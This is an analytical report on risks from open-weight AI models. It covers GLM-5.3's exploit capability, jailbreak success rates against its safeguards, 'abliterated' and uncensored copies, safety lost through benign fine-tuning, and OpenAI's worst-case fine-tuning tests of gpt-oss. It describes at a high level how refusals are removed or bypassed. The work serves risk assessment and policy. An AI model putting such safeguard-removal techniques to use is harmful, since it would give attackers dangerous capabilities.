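Wagner nevertheless sees the delay as a sign that Chinese developers are managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way, and he has a point. Z.ai took no comparable precaution when it released GLM-5.2 two months earlier. With GLM-5.3, it publicly accepted that a model's cyber capability can be a reason to hold back the weights, which makes it easier to ask for a longer delay next time.

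### What CAISI and Anthropic found after the release

CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI later estimated a longer lag.

On September 29 Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that GLM-5.3 has strong capabilities of the same kind as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

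Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models that customers might replace with free downloadable ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that the company was campaigning for AI regulation and considering a stock-market listing when it published the report. These interests are a good reason to look for independent support for each of the report's findings.

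The capability findings are well supported. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the counts for two benchmarks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On an internal Anthropic benchmark of 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four and GLM-5.2 in none. That result is weak by itself, because if the two models were equally good, all four successes would still go to the same model about one time in eight.

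The ExploitBench result is much stronger evidence of a jump. In July, neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks. A model that succeeds in 12.2% of independent attempts has about a 0.5% chance of failing all 41 (0.878^41). The real chance is higher because attempts at similar flaws aren't fully independent and the test set-ups may have differed, but GLM-5.3 is very probably better at finishing exploits than K3. Anthropic's result much weakens the argument in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which cited K3's failure as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat.

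CAISI's four-month estimate agrees with Anthropic's comparison, since Mythos Preview appeared about four months before GLM-5.3. Irregular's results also fit, as GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GLM-5.2 had finished none of Irregular's long attacks. Closed models still did much better in similar but not identical tests, with GPT-6 Astra completing nine of ten.

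Anthropic also had human researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller Flash model combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. The testers were security researchers, so a novice might have needed far longer or failed. But the low cost means attackers can now afford to turn many more published flaws into working attacks, which increases the risk to organisations that are slow to install updates.

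### How reliable the safeguard results are

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests. Their success rate ranged from 64% to 100% depending on the technique, and one technique worked 92% of the time. None of these attacks succeeded against safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic's opening summary gives only percentages, but how much the Claude result shows depends heavily on the number of attempts. By the formula used for GLM-5.2's refusals, no successes in 30 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 10%. It also depends on how Anthropic scored a success, because a reply that merely starts to comply is much less dangerous than one that contains a working attack.

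The comparison also has the same limitation as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, because a safeguarded Claude model can have filters around it and the downloaded GLM-5.3 has none. Anthropic would have to run the same attacks on a Claude model with its outer safeguards switched off to show that Anthropic is better at training models to refuse.

Tom's Hardware reports that, when no one tried to bypass its safeguards, the released GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. But it refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had shown a similar pattern, refusing malicious questions but not technical tasks, so the added refusal training doesn't seem to have fixed the main weakness that CAISI described in July.

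CAISI's reported findings on GLM-5.3 concern its capability, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 64% to 100% figures. Its work on GLM-5.2 offers limited evidence of stronger safeguards, since public jailbreaks had little effect on that model's refusals. Anthropic may have used better techniques, or GLM-5.3 may be easier to get around. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, had already warned in July that users can circumvent the safeguards of any self-hosted model. Anthropic's general conclusion that the safeguards are weak is therefore credible, but the exact rates need to be independently replicated. The GLM-5.3 results would be easy to check because anyone can download the model.

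### Four choices for a developer

A developer that finds its new model is good at building exploits has four main options, which differ mostly in who gets the model first and whether anyone can monitor how people use it.

| Choice | What it gives defenders | What it leaves to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights immediately | Full, private access for everyone, including small teams | The same model on the same day, unmonitored |
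| Delay the weights briefly | A few weeks' head start for selected partners | Monitored access at first, then the full model |
| Restrict access indefinitely | Full capability for vetted organisations | Theft of the weights, deceiving the vetting process, or other models |
| Keep the weights private but offer a public service | Filtered access for everyone | Whatever gets past the filters and account bans |

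Immediate release is best for defenders whom the large companies overlook. Z.ai argues that a few closed-model providers should not control advanced defensive tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams need them too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) supports part of this argument, noting that the most advanced models are often expensive and hard for researchers to get. But it also notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without those models, so defenders may lose less from a delay than Z.ai implies.

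Downloaded weights give attackers privacy as well as capability. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security blogger joshuasaxe181906 argues that private AI agents could help criminals at many stages of an attack, and that one person could direct a team of these agents. On this view, a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors can be more dangerous than a stronger one that requires an account.

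A short delay helps only to the extent that defenders can use the time. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a flaw that a partner found during Z.ai's two weeks would often still be unfixed when the weights were released. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had over four months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, so most of defenders' head start against GLM-5.3 came from Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview.

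Lasting restrictions extend that head start, but they leave one company to decide who counts as a defender. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never get through the vetting. Z.ai's plans include a partial solution, an initiative called "Open Source Shield" that lets maintainers have a GLM model scan their code. Z.ai could run these scans on its own servers without publishing any weights.

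A filtered public service would reach more people than a vetting scheme, and it would let Z.ai close abusive accounts. But filters also block legitimate work. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after guardrails on US models blocked its requests for help investigating a breach. Companies may also be unwilling to send confidential code to Z.ai. Attackers could still use GLM-5.2, and because all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, a well-funded group could try to reproduce them from the older weights. Most criminals lack the computing power and expertise this would take.

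Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called GLM-5.3 another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. If he is right, no developer can keep these capabilities from attackers forever, which makes the timing of each release more important. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers for several months, used it to scan code for maintainers, and published the weights once the maintainers had fixed the worst flaws. It would have risked losing users to Moonshot or DeepSeek, which could have released a comparable model first. A developer that delays alone also gains little safety if a rival publishes an equally capable model the following week.

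## Modified copies: what happens to refusals after download

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, partly to strengthen the model's safeguards. A company now sells access to a version without them, according to SC Media. Customers use it through a web browser or an API, so they don't need expensive hardware. Z.ai's licence probably won't stop this, because its security review applies only to the largest hosting companies. The seller lets customers add their own guardrails but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

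The company is selling a modified copy, which is a downloaded model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. People also share modified copies under the labels "uncensored" and "abliterated". These copies remain useful because a model learns chemistry, biology and programming from the text in its main training run, before refusal training begins. Refusal training mostly teaches the model to withhold that knowledge when a request is harmful. It leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, where it remains after someone removes the refusals.

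### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference the refusals make. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their refusals. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

They wanted to know each model's effective dangerous capability, which they define as its capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. A direct test would need realistic, high-risk questions with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimated two quantities separately and multiplied them:

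effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy comes from a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cyber. These questions are generally harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but they indicate a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. The compliance rate is the share of a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The safety gap is the modified copy's effective dangerous capability minus the original's.

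Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 60% accuracy and refuses 90% of dangerous requests. It complies with the other 10%, so it gives usable answers to about 6% of all dangerous requests (0.60 × 0.10). A modified copy with the same accuracy that refuses only 2% would give usable answers to about 59% (0.60 × 0.98). The safety gap is then about 53 percentage points, all of it due to the drop in refusals.

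The real results followed this pattern. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the modified models complied with up to 95% and were about as accurate.

The gap also widened with model size. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. If both models went from 4% compliance to 95%, their safety gaps would be about 50 and 77 points. These gaps probably understate the difference in knowledge, because random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy was about 40% for the small model and 80% for the large one.

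As released, the models showed almost none of this increase in dangerous capability, because the larger ones contained more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A developer that tested only the finished models would have concluded that the largest was about as safe to publish as the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

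A narrow gap isn't necessarily reassuring either. As shipped, Llama 3.3 70B complied with dangerous requests far more often than the rest of its family, so its gap is narrower only because its safeguards were worse. GLM-5.2, a more extreme case, refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, so removing its refusals would make it barely more useful for that work. The modified copy's score therefore matters more than the gap when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights.

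Altering a model doesn't always make it much less useful, so developers can't count on the damage to protect anyone. When the researchers tested modified models on harmless trivia questions, one type of modification lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another type left the quality almost unchanged.

The estimate is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested only two model families, both much older than GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than writing correct instructions, so a high score may overstate how much a model could help an attacker. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous questions it answers as on the harmless ones. The study covers the loss of refusals but not extra training that adds dangerous skills, which OpenAI tested on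 gpt-oss.

### Tech Against Terrorism's tests

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, ran a broader and more recent comparison. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the group tested models with 627 requests for information that a terrorist planning an attack would need. The group ranked 134 models in October 2026.

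Each model got a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the most severe subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Eighty-one models failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and only two, both from Anthropic, provisionally passed.

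This rule is strict because a model that fails once gets the same verdict as one that answers everything. The scores are more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, scored 97 as shipped, and a modified copy scored about 3. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3-7B scored 99 as shipped, but a modified copy gave a detailed answer to a request that the original had refused. A near-perfect score for the original is evidently a poor guide to what people can get from a modified copy.

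All 13 modified copies failed. With a sample this small, up to about a fifth of such copies could still pass, by the formula used for GLM-5.2's refusals. But a copy that passed would presumably still refuse most harmful requests, which would mean the modification had not worked.

CBS News reported that open and closed models scored similarly as shipped, but ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says closed models did better on average. Both could be right if the difference was small. The averages may also cover different groups of models. Including the modified copies would lower the open-weight average a lot. For example, if 100 ordinary open-weight models averaged 85, adding 13 copies that scored 3 would reduce the average to about 76.

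The original models' refusals also depended heavily on how users described themselves. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern in CAISI's tests. Many models therefore have weaknesses before anyone modifies them, though modified copies give usable responses far more often than 16.9% of the time.

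According to CBS News, the scores reflect how readily a model gives out the requested information, not whether anyone could use it in practice. A small model can answer every question and get many of them wrong. Given the safety-gap results, the same score can therefore represent very different levels of danger. A modified copy with 8 billion parameters and one with 750 billion might both score 3, but the larger one would probably give more accurate answers.

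ENTER.CO reports that the first modified copy of a new model now appears in under three days on average, down from more than 24 days in 2024. Within a day of one Alibaba release in the summer of 2026, builds advertised as modified were online, and the group ran one of them on a laptop. A developer that waits until after release to see whether anyone removes the refusals will therefore find out within days, but by then it can no longer withdraw the model.

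Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, says the benchmark costs $500 to run. A developer could easily afford to run it on a modified copy before publishing the weights. Tech Against Terrorism also wants developers to test how hard each model's safeguards are to remove, and to publish the results.

### Refusals lost by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could compromise a model's safety even when the training examples were harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four later papers with similar findings.

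*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did. A company that checked the maths problems for dangerous content would have found no reason for concern.

The largest reported effect comes from models that process speech and other sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three such models and four harmless datasets. After fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87%. The 87% figure came from harmless examples that the researchers had specially selected, so a typical company should expect a smaller effect. The fine-tuned models could still detect harmful requests but had stopped refusing them.

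This result suggests that recognising a harmful request and declining it are partly separate in the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes the related argument that refusals depend on a mechanism that harmless fine-tuning can disrupt. On this view, some of the safety training survives, which would explain why developers can recover the refusals.

Although these measurements are recent, the text models tested, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024. GLM-5.2 is more than 90 times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. A current large model might lose more or fewer of its refusals. To find out, someone would have to fine-tune GLM-5.2 or K3 on an ordinary business task and run the same refusal tests before and after.

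A business that adapts an open-weight model should also run those tests on its own version, because the developer's published refusal rate may no longer apply. EU law won't usually require this, because a small fine-tuning job doesn't make the business a provider. Dombrowski and colleagues describe how the mistake could spread if an honest user publishes the fine-tuned model or offers it through an API, and malicious people then use it.

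Accidental loss is easier to address than deliberate removal because the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep the refusals. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a form of fine-tuning that preserved safety much better in its tests while keeping most of the improvement in maths. An honest company could adopt a similar method, but anyone who wants a model without refusals would fine-tune it another way.

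### How many modified copies there are

Published counts of modified copies differ by a factor of almost 50, because they cover different dates and different kinds of model. All of the following are for Hugging Face:

| Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | "Abliterated" models |
| Study published in August 2025 | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any |
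| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | "Abliterated" models |
| Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards |

The 2024 and May 2026 counts, both from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, use the same definition, so they give the best estimate of growth. A tenfold increase over that period means the number doubled roughly every five to eight months, depending on when in 2024 the first count took place. Removing refusals once took considerable expertise but has become much easier.

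The September figure of 29,000, from Tech Against Terrorism, includes models modified in other ways, so it does not mean that the number of "abliterated" models grew fivefold in four months. WXXI News cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models outnumbered the others. The two groups together therefore probably came to little more than 12,000 in May. At the earlier rate of growth, the total would have reached about 17,000 to 21,000 by late September.

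Growth may have sped up, but double counting probably explains part of the remaining difference. A repository is the page and files for one upload, and people often upload compressed versions of a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One modified model could easily account for several repositories. The count also relies on uploaders' descriptions, and some of these models may refuse more requests than advertised.

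The 2025 figure comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, in which Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for models without safeguards, regardless of how they were labelled. They mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and which datasets had gone into them, then inferred which ones lacked safeguards. To check the method, they tested 84 randomly chosen flagged models, and all 84 were uncensored. If the sample was representative, at most about 3.5% of the 11,598 flagged models were false alarms.

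But many of those models aren't modified copies. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads, and Mistral itself published it without moderation mechanisms, so nobody had to remove its refusals. Most people who downloaded it may have just wanted a free model to build on. The study's headline figures are good evidence of how easily people can find a model that won't refuse, but they greatly overstate the popularity of modified copies.

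### What Hugging Face allows

Most of these copies are on Hugging Face, whose rules could apply to them. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a tracking service's record of the rules as of August 2026, the company can remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts. Under the policy, uploaders should reduce the risk of misuse before they upload a model. The company acts immediately on some listed categories of content and, according to ConductAtlas, moderates models outside them case by case.

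Case-by-case moderation leaves room for disagreement about modified copies. Lin and colleagues consider uploading an uncensored model a violation of the policy, and they wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face intervened only after users reported one. A year later, over 29,000 repositories openly advertised models without safeguards, so the company evidently does not remove models for the label alone.

Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that the company "conducts ongoing moderation" and regularly acts on models and datasets that break its rules. He also said research shows "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because a model that refuses whatever looks dangerous can also block useful work. He welcomed Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark as one signal among many, but said some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open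 research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe.

Jernite is right that a missing refusal doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. A modified copy of a very small model may contain little information that would help an attacker. But this argument is weaker for a modified copy of GLM-5.3, and a policy that judges cases individually could treat the two copies differently.

Other evidence also suggests that Hugging Face enforces its rules loosely. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a 2026 study in which AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested image-editing tools on the site. Hugging Face bans sexual images made without the subject's consent, but AI Forensics found "virtually no safeguards" to stop people from uploading tools that produce them. Seven of the nine most popular tools it tested complied with a request for such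 an image. The study covered image tools, not language models, so it shows only that a written ban may have little effect if nobody checks uploads.

Tech Against Terrorism proposes that hosting companies keep any modified copy that fails an independent test out of search results and recommendations, and require people to verify their identity before downloading one. All 13 copies it tested failed, so this would cover nearly all modified copies. But the group needs a better threshold than its pass mark, because 81 of the 134 models in its ranking also failed. A rule based on the score would easily separate a model that scored 97 from one that scored 3.

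The proposal would mostly affect casual users. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on five other leading platforms, so a determined person could download those elsewhere. Someone with modest skills could also make a new copy from the original weights. Still, a teenager who types "uncensored" into a search box may give up when nothing appears. The restriction would not affect ordinary open-weight models, which Tech Against Terrorism (2026) says it is not arguing to ban.

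### Who uses modified copies

It is hard to know how people use modified copies, because models can run on private computers without sending usage records to anyone. The best evidence comes from services that advertise them. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications and found 52 that ran on uncensored models. They also found 229 open-source applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums.

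Most of the applications offered unrestricted chat, erotic role-play or storytelling, though some helped with hacking or wrote malicious code. Some of the sexual content involved children. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On the forums, experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. These findings also cover uncensored models that never had refusals, so modified copies account for only part of the activity.

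Developers have little power over these services. At least a quarter of the uncensored models behind the web applications were running in breach of their licences, according to the study. A copyright claim is unlikely to deter people who run an illegal service, because they have already accepted greater risks.

There is far less evidence of use by terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot and no other sign that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described Nazi took a model without guardrails, gave it a persona and sold it for $14.88, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. When researchers tested the chatbot, it answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. The case does not show that a buyer used a modified copy to plan an attack.

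Another possible case, even less certain, comes from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that studies extremist groups. In January 2026 it described a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and the user may have meant any chatbot with weak safeguards.

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of more than 30 real plots and attacks in which people used an AI tool as an operational assistant, with more than 70 associated deaths. The list seems to contradict its finding of almost no use by extremists, most likely because the list covers AI tools of every kind, including ordinary chatbots, while the finding concerns modified copies. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails, so an attacker may not need a modified copy.

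The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that terrorists don't use modified copies. Police can ask the operator of a closed model for a suspect's conversations, but for a self-hosted copy they would need the suspect's computer. Prosecutions also come months or years after the events, and modified copies have become common only recently. But if use were widespread, a few more cases would probably have surfaced through seized devices or informants. The evidence so far is much stronger for concern about what modified copies make possible than for the claim that terrorists commonly use them.

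Modified copies also have legitimate users. Security testers use them to reproduce harmful behaviour and check whether their defences work, because an ordinary model may refuse to play the attacker. Samuel Hunter of NCITE says law enforcement agencies may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. A programmer who writes software for making these copies told NPR that a small group of companies shouldn't decide which questions are acceptable. He also argued that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

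SC Media reports that some security firms find these copies valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. The copies may add little for agentic cyber tasks, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 already accept much of that work without modification. Police forces and established security firms could also pass an identity check fairly easily. Independent researchers and hobbyists would have the most to lose from such a check, because they may have good reasons for wanting an unrestricted model but no employer to vouch for them.

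## gpt-oss: a developer tests its own model after harmful fine-tuning

Removing a model's refusals gives people access to capabilities it already has. An attacker with more money and skill could also train the model to be better at a dangerous task. OpenAI tested for both possibilities before it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result.

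### Why OpenAI tested an altered model

Google and Meta had estimated the possible harm from earlier open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that these rates measure only the released version, which anyone with the weights can change. The developer therefore needs to know how dangerous someone could realistically make the model.

The word "realistically" matters because an attacker with unlimited resources could train a dangerous model from scratch and wouldn't need gpt-oss. OpenAI imagined a technically skilled group that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss by itself. This is a demanding standard, because such a group might have been able to pay for the larger model's whole training run and mainly lacked the expertise. According to OpenAI's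 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $4.2 million.

### What the altered versions could do

OpenAI trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI also trained one version further on biology, with web search, and another on hacking competitions. It used the same training system as for its own reasoning models. It kept the altered versions private and published only an outline of the method.

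For biology, OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals, so that both models would show their full ability. The charts in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* give these scores, in percent:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b as shipped | Altered for biology | o3 | Best of the other open-weight models | Expert benchmark |
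|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | About 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find a mistake in a published laboratory procedure. In TroubleshootingBench, it has to do the same for 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work and that aren't available online.

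Removing the refusals made by far the biggest difference. The shipped model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, and it scored 62.5% once the refusals were removed. Web search and the biology training added another nine points. On the two laboratory tests, all of OpenAI's changes together added less than three points, and the altered model still scored well below the experts. It had learned a lot of biology from text but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed.

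OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with professional-level competition challenges, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The altered model's reported score was 24.8% and o3's was 27.7%, consistent with the three-point gap in OpenAI's model card. The extra training hardly helped, since the altered model's score was within the margin of error of the shipped model's.

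An attacker doesn't have to stop after 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated how the success rate would grow with the number of attempts *k*:

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how similar repeated attempts are. If all attempts were independent, *α* would be 1, and a model that solved 24.8% of the challenges within 12 attempts would need about 58 to reach 75%. But a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way, which lowers *α*, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts. They think a well-funded attacker might manage that many on private machines while searching open-source code for flaws. On a live network, making so many attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay unnoticed.

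OpenAI also tried the models on five simulated networks, four of them easy. No model, including o3, broke into any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models had some success with hints, but the model card says none solved a scenario even then. OpenAI ran 30 trials, so by the formula used for GLM-5.2's refusals, the true success rate on any one network could still have been almost 10%.

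The shipped gpt-oss model never refused in these cyber tests, so refusals did not hold it back. It mostly failed in ways that would hurt performance on any long task, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. The shipped model's cyber results therefore gave a fair picture of the worst case, but its score of zero on the long-form biology questions was badly misleading.

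### The argument for releasing the weights

OpenAI's case for the release had three premises:

1. Even after harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b was less capable than o3.
2. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity.
3. Other open-weight models were already about as capable in biology.

A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known biological threats. If the altered model is weaker than o3, and o3 is below High, an attacker with the assumed resources could not bring gpt-oss up to High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, accepted that conclusion. The third premise supports a separate claim, that publishing the weights would give attackers little they could not already download.

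Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the ICLR 2026 conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

### Whether the altered model was really weaker than o3

OpenAI's own tests support the first premise, especially the two on laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues write that the altered model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but o3 ranks first in the model card, so it is best to treat the two models as equal on that test.

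SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran its own biology benchmarks with OpenAI. On the three with charted scores for both models, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on two and did worse on the third, averaging 50.1% to o3's 50.4%. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the two performed similarly. OpenAI reports that SecureBio also tested the models by hand and on longer tasks, and found the altered model less reliable and less thorough than o3. The evidence therefore shows that the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, which is slightly weaker than the premise.

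That is not enough, because o3 was close to High in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on all four of OpenAI's biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Much of the reassurance about gpt-oss therefore came from ProtocolQA, where the altered model scored only about half as well as the experts.

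OpenAI tried hard to get the most out of the model. It is one of the best companies at this kind of training, so few attackers could have used the same budget as well. But Wallace and colleagues admit that they had fairly little specialist data, none of it covering newly discovered flaws in real software, and used simple supporting tools. Tencent's result on CyberGym suggests how much a model can gain from better tools. OpenAI's researchers tried several other ways to improve the cyber score, and none added more than four percentage points.

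The assumptions about the attacker also leave out some plausible routes to misuse. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. Someone else could then misuse a much more capable model without paying for any of the training. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case.

### What outside reviewers asked for

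OpenAI shared a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training with METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. It considers five of those six implemented and the other partly addressed. OpenAI added training material on mistakes in laboratory procedures and corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had made models look more capable than they were. It also reported how the model performed with only its refusals removed, which helps distinguish inability from refusal when a model scores zero.

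OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to use better supporting software in every test, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

In the remaining one, the reviewers wanted an estimate of how much attackers could achieve with two models, a strong closed one for most of the work and an open-weight one for the steps that the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that the comparison would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its tests, most of which use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. That is a fair point about the tests, but it doesn't answer the reviewers' question. gpt-oss could add more danger than its own scores suggest if it can do the steps that closed models refuse.

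METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Nobody outside the company can therefore check the second premise, which makes it the weakest part of the public argument.

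METR did its review under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI checked METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### How marginal risk can add up

The third premise is about marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with other models. There is a good case for considering it, because if an equally capable model is already online, keeping a new one private prevents very little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else.

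The evidence that gpt-oss added little in biology is fairly good but not uniform. At least one rival matched or came close to the altered model on the long-form questions and on tacit knowledge. But both the shipped and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals on TroubleshootingBench, which tests the practical laboratory problems that a novice may need the most help with.

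The comparison also favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune the rival models and ran them without web search on its internal tests. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher and reduced gpt-oss's lead, which makes the claim of low marginal risk more credible. However, OpenAI measured the worst case only for its own model.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. While the work was under way, two other companies released the weights of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Adding these models to the comparison made the same gpt-oss weights look less risky, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

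This is a general problem with marginal risk. In an invented example, suppose the best downloadable model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability and a score of 60 would be intolerable. If each developer accepts a four-point increase, the fifth release reaches 60, though each developer can truthfully say it added little. The least cautious developer also sets the baseline for everyone else.

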